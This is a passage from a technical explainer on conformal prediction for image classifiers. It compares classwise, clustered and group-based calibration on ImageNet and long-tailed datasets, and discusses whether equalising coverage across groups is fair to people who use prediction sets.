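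In Ding and colleagues' ImageNet experiments with an average of ten calibration images per class, classwise sets contained 354 labels, compared with 1.9 for standard calibration. About a third of the classes probably had too few images for a finite threshold and so appeared in every set, which would account for some 330 of those labels. CovGap was also higher with classwise calibration, at 7.7 points compared with 5.2.

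### Sharing thresholds between similar classes

Clustered calibration, which Ding and colleagues introduced in the same paper, pools the images of classes with similar score distributions.

1. Split the calibration images at random into two parts, one for forming clusters and one for computing thresholds.
2. In the clustering part, compute the scores of each class's images at their true label. Summarise them by five quantiles, at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%.
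3. Set aside every class with fewer than nine images in this part.
4. Group the remaining classes by running k-means on their lists of quantiles. Each class counts in proportion to the square root of its number of images, so classes with more data have more influence on the clusters.
5. In the other part of the data, pool the scores of all classes in a cluster and compute one threshold from them. The classes set aside in step 3 use the standard threshold, computed from all of this part.

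Clustering uses most of the data when there are many classes, because each class needs its own summary. With 1,000 classes and at least nine images per class, the rule Ding and colleagues used assigns 93% of the images to clustering. If classes average 50 images and the rarest has 30, about 3,500 images remain to set 13 thresholds, or about 270 per threshold.

The method guarantees 90% coverage for each cluster as a whole. Coverage for a class within the cluster can be lower, but by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound described earlier, it is at least 1 − α − ε if no two classes in the cluster are more than ε apart. Because ε isn't known exactly, the bound explains why the method works but doesn't certify any particular class's coverage.

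The table gives CovGap and average set size on ImageNet with the softmax score.

| Calibration images per class (average) | Standard | Classwise | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 7.7 points, 354.4 labels | 4.9 points, 2.5 labels |
| 20 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 5.4 points, 23.0 labels | 3.9 points, 2.7 labels |
| 50 | 5.3 points, 1.9 labels | 3.4 points, 5.1 labels | 3.1 points, 2.6 labels |
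| 75 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 2.8 points, 4.2 labels | 2.8 points, 2.7 labels |

At 75 calibration images per class, clustered and classwise calibration both have a coverage gap of 2.8 points, but clustered sets are a third smaller. The random choice of calibration images would produce a gap of about that size by itself, so classwise calibration can't reduce it much further without more data.

Changing the thresholds enlarges the sets much less here than changing the score does. Standard calibration with APS reduces the gap to 2.6 points, but the sets average almost 26 labels. Adding clustering to APS reduces the gap only to 2.2 points at 75 images per class, with 27 labels per set.

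Clustered calibration reduces set size relative to classwise calibration by more on the imbalanced wildlife photographs. At 75 images per class, classwise calibration has a coverage gap of 4.8 points with 55 labels per set, and clustered calibration has a gap of 5.3 points with 3.8 labels. Standard calibration has a gap of 7.0 points with 3.2 labels.

Ding and colleagues base their advice for a 90% target on the amount of calibration data:

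- If most classes have fewer than about ten images, use standard calibration. RAPS usually gives more even class coverage, and the softmax score gives smaller sets.
- With an average of about 20 to 75 images per class, use clustered calibration with the softmax score or RAPS.
- Above about 75, clustered calibration still does well, and classwise calibration is an alternative if the classes are balanced.
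- If even the rarest class has about 100 images, use classwise calibration.

These boundaries come from four image datasets and depend on the score. Classwise calibration becomes competitive at around 20 to 40 images per class with the softmax score, but at 50 to 100 with RAPS. A stricter coverage target also requires more images.

### When most classes are rare

Neither classwise nor clustered calibration works well when the class distribution has a very long tail. Liu, Huang and Ong found that, on their smaller long-tailed ImageNet test with a 95% target, clustered calibration excluded every class from clustering, which made it equivalent to standard calibration. Several newer methods therefore replace the guarantee for each class with a weaker goal.

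One option is to change the score. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon divide the network's probability for a label by the label's frequency in the training data, and call the result *prevalence-adjusted softmax*. Suppose a common species makes up 10% of the training images and a rare one 0.1%, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02 for a new image. The ratios are 6 and 20, so the rare species is added to the prediction set first. If the probabilities and frequencies are exactly right, no other rule with the same average set size has higher macro-coverage.

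On PlantNet-300k, which has 1,081 species, the adjusted score more than halved the number of species with coverage below 50% while adding one label to the average set. At 90% marginal coverage, standard calibration with the plain softmax score averaged 1.57 labels per set and left 421 species below 50% coverage. The adjusted score averaged 2.57 labels and left 180. Classwise calibration left none, but its sets averaged 780 labels. Most species have fewer than ten test images, so the exact counts are noisy. The adjusted score still guarantees only marginal coverage, and a species that the network hardly ever recognises can remain uncovered.

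Ding, Fermanian and Salmon's other method, Interp-Q, replaces infinite class thresholds with 1, the highest possible softmax score, and then takes a weighted average of the classwise and standard thresholds. With a weight of 0.99 on the classwise threshold, the average set on PlantNet-300k fell from 780 labels to 7.6. Sets shrink this much because the network gives most rare labels a probability very close to zero. If the standard threshold is 0.9, a species without calibration images gets a threshold of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999, so its label is included only if its probability is at least 0.001, which it isn't for most photographs. The smaller sets come with a weaker marginal guarantee, 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α, or 80% for a 90% target. Measured coverage stayed close to 90%, though it falls to 81% in a contrived example.

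Bhattacharyya and colleagues guarantee macro-coverage. They keep a single threshold but weight the calibration images so that every class has the same total weight, then raise the coverage target by the largest weight of any one image. With 1,000 classes, this correction is at most 0.1 percentage points, even if some class has only one calibration image. Classwise calibration would put that class's label in every prediction set.

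On 857 iNaturalist species with about six calibration images per class, the method reached 90.1% macro-coverage with an average of 7.5 labels per set, using the frequency-adjusted score and a 90% target. Classwise calibration reached 94.0%, but its sets averaged 206 labels. High coverage of some species can still offset low coverage of others in the macro-coverage average. If classes without calibration images hold more than 10% of the total weight, the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every label. The guarantee still holds if users choose the weights after counting the images in each class, so they can drop the empty classes, but those classes then have no coverage guarantee.

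Liu, Huang and Ong instead add a RAPS-style penalty for low-ranked labels, but only for labels in the head (the common classes). This lowers coverage of common classes, so the shared threshold has to rise to keep marginal coverage on target, which raises coverage of rare classes. On the larger of their long-tailed ImageNet tests, the head–tail gap for the softmax score fell from 7.5 points to 0.8, while the average set grew from 14.8 labels to 19.2. Using separate thresholds for the head and the tail narrowed the gap almost as much, to 1.3 points, with an average set of 17.7 labels. It is also simpler and guarantees the target coverage for each group.

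A softer version scales the penalty by class frequency to even out coverage across individual classes. On the same test, it cut CovGap for the softmax score from 14.4 points to 12.7, but the sets grew from 16.9 labels to 41.7. Plain APS had a gap of 13.4 points with 38.4 labels, so switching scores alone gave most of this improvement. The softer penalty works better with APS, where it cut the gap to 12.8 points and the set size to 35.5 labels.

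Sometimes the user can supply more information instead of accepting a longer list. Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025), in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, consider people who take several photographs of the same plant. A simple rule is to build a classwise set for each photograph and keep the labels that appear in at least half of them. This rule is too cautious, because with five photographs, 99 calibration images of the species and a 90% target, the true label would appear in three or more sets about 99% of the time. Fermanian and colleagues work out the exact distribution of this count. In this example, it lets them raise the cut-off to four sets out of five, which removes more wrong labels and still covers the true label 91% of the time. However, the calculation treats the photographs as exchangeable with the calibration images, and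 five pictures of one plant in the same light are more alike than that assumption allows. Each class also still needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images.

### Gaps between groups of inputs

For groups that depend on the input, such as age bands or types of scanner, the same construction works with one threshold per group. This is called *Mondrian* conformal prediction, and classwise calibration is a special case. Each group needs enough calibration images, the groups must not overlap, and the group of each new input must be known. Jang and Lee tried calibrating by difficulty group, which meets the last condition because the group is computed from the image.

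Kaur and colleagues target confident mistakes. They build on a method by Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès in which the threshold is a function of the input instead of one number. Kaur and colleagues use a polynomial in the network's confidence and the trust score, fitted by quantile regression on the calibration scores. The threshold can then rise and let in more labels when the network is confident about an image that resembles training images of another class. Apart from slight overcoverage, the guarantee is the weighted relaxation mentioned earlier, with polynomials of the same degree as the weights h(x). This is weaker than 90% coverage in every band of confidence and trust.

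The table compares standard calibration (before the arrow) with the trust-score method (after it) at a 90% target. The first three result columns show coverage gaps in percentage points, each for a different grouping of the test images.

| Images | Confidence and trust | Confidence and rank of true label | Class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.4 → 4.4 | 33.1 → 23.7 | 7.2 → 6.0 | 4.3 → 22.4 |
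| ImageNet, long-tailed | 4.5 → 2.2 | 19.9 → 17.1 | 8.3 → 7.9 | 50.4 → 58.6 |
| Places365 | 5.8 → 4.4 | 25.6 → 22.1 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 14.2 → 16.0 |
| Places365, long-tailed | 5.6 → 1.7 | 13.2 → 11.8 | 5.3 → 5.7 | 43.5 → 37.1 |

The method reliably narrows the coverage gap between bands of confidence and trust, as intended. Its effect on the class gap is small, and slightly negative on the long-tailed scenes. On ImageNet, its sets are five times as large as standard ones, and the class gap shrinks by only 1.2 points. Kaur and colleagues describe the sets as not significantly larger, which is fair for three of the datasets. The large remaining gaps in the rank column are hard to interpret because the rank groups depend on the true label.

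A simpler alternative is to set a separate threshold for each band of confidence and trust. On Places365, this cut the gap between bands to 2.4 points and reduced the set size to 12.8 labels. But on ImageNet it widened the gap to 8.0 points and raised marginal coverage to 93%, probably because some bands had very few calibration images.

Kaur and colleagues also tested whether the trust score can replace information about patients. On the photographs of skin conditions, the gap between skin types was 1.9 points with standard calibration, 1.8 with a threshold for each skin type and 1.7 with trust scores, which don't use skin type. These differences are about the size of their standard errors, and the sets grew from 27 labels to 30, so there is little evidence that either repair helped on this dataset.

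### Is equal coverage the right aim?

All these repairs rest on the assumption that even coverage is good for the people concerned. *With Malice Towards None* (2019), by Yaniv Romano and colleagues, proposed *equalised coverage* as a standard of fairness, meaning the same coverage in every protected group, such as men and women. The main argument for it is that a stated error rate of 10% should mean the same thing to everyone. It is also practical, because calibration by group can guarantee it for any model and nobody needs to know how people will use the sets. Many researchers adopted it, and some still develop it. *FedCF* (2025), for example, searches for the smallest sets that keep coverage differences between groups within a limit the user chooses.

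Critics accept the guarantee but doubt that it delivers fairness. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) points out that two groups can have equal coverage overall but unequal coverage among people with the same outcome. In its income data, intervals that equalised coverage between men and women covered about 65% of low-income men and 55% of low-income women. The paper proposes equalising coverage among people with the same outcome instead, and proves that the two standards cannot both be met perfectly.

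The objection with the most direct evidence concerns what happens when people use the sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran pre-registered randomised trials with 600 paid participants across three tasks. Participants named a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, a person's occupation from a short biography, or the emotion in a voice recording. Each answered 50 questions after 20 practice rounds. In each task, one group of 50 worked unaided and three other groups of 50 saw prediction sets with about 90% coverage. One of these three groups saw sets built with a single shared threshold, another saw sets built with a separate threshold for each protected group, and the third saw sets from a non-conformal method that fixes the average set size.

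For each protected group, Cresswell and colleagues estimated how much the sets improved the odds of a correct answer compared with working unaided. They then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means the sets helped all groups equally. The table shows what changed when each protected group had its own threshold instead of a shared one.

| Task (protected groups) | Largest coverage difference | Largest difference in average set size | Ratio of improvements |
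|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (four age groups) | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 labels | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies (women and men) | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 labels | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices (women and men) | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 labels | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. The network does worse on photographs of older people, so their sets must grow to reach 90% coverage, and longer sets are less helpful to someone who has to pick one answer. With the shared threshold, the sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 8% for photographs of older people and by 34% for those of younger people. With separate thresholds, compared with unaided participants, the odds were 9% lower for photographs of older people and 37% higher for those of younger people. Several single-group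 estimates, including both for older people, were not statistically significant, so the main evidence is that the same pattern appeared in all three tasks.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming instead for equal set sizes across groups, or for equal shares of one-label sets. Their experiment is better evidence that equalising coverage can do harm than that equalising set size prevents it. No participant saw sets built to have equal sizes in each group, so the recommendation is based on a correlation across the trials, and the trials with the non-conformal method don't fully fit that correlation. For biographies, that method's average set sizes for women and men differed by only 0.01 labels, but the ratio of improvements was 1.34, as bad as with separate thresholds.

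In a follow-up, *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the participants with language models, which made it easier to test five calibration methods, and added a fourth task about incomes. Two of its authors also worked on the original trials. In all four tasks, benefits tended to be less equal under methods with more equal coverage and more equal under methods with more equal set sizes. Each trend line is fitted to only five methods, though, and the models are a rough substitute for people. As in the human trials, separate thresholds for each group were worse in every task, but the size of the difference did not match. For voices, the ratio exceeded 1 by 0.28 with people and by 0.79 with the model.

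Liu, Yu and colleagues recommend clustered calibration, which groups classes by their scores and doesn't use protected attributes. It was among the fairest methods on average, and it helped the models more than a method that limits set size directly. In the biography and voice tasks, the difference in set size between women and men was smallest with two clusters.

Equalizing set sizes across groups has a limit. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) treats set size as a measure of the ambiguity that remains in an input, and uses results from information theory to explain when large sets may be unavoidable. If one group's inputs are more ambiguous, shrinking that group's sets makes more of them miss the right answer.

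Whether higher coverage is worth a longer list depends on who reads the list. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon simulate two extreme users, an expert who always recognises the right label if it is in the set and a guesser who picks a label from the set at random. Suppose a hard group can have either six labels with 90% coverage or two labels with 70% coverage. The expert is right 90% of the time with the long list and 70% with the short one, while the guesser is right 15% of the time with the long list and 35% with the short one. People who see a photograph for one second are probably closer to the guesser. A botanist who can check each suggested species against reference pictures is closer to the expert, and would find the right answer less often if the list were shortened to match the length of other groups' lists.
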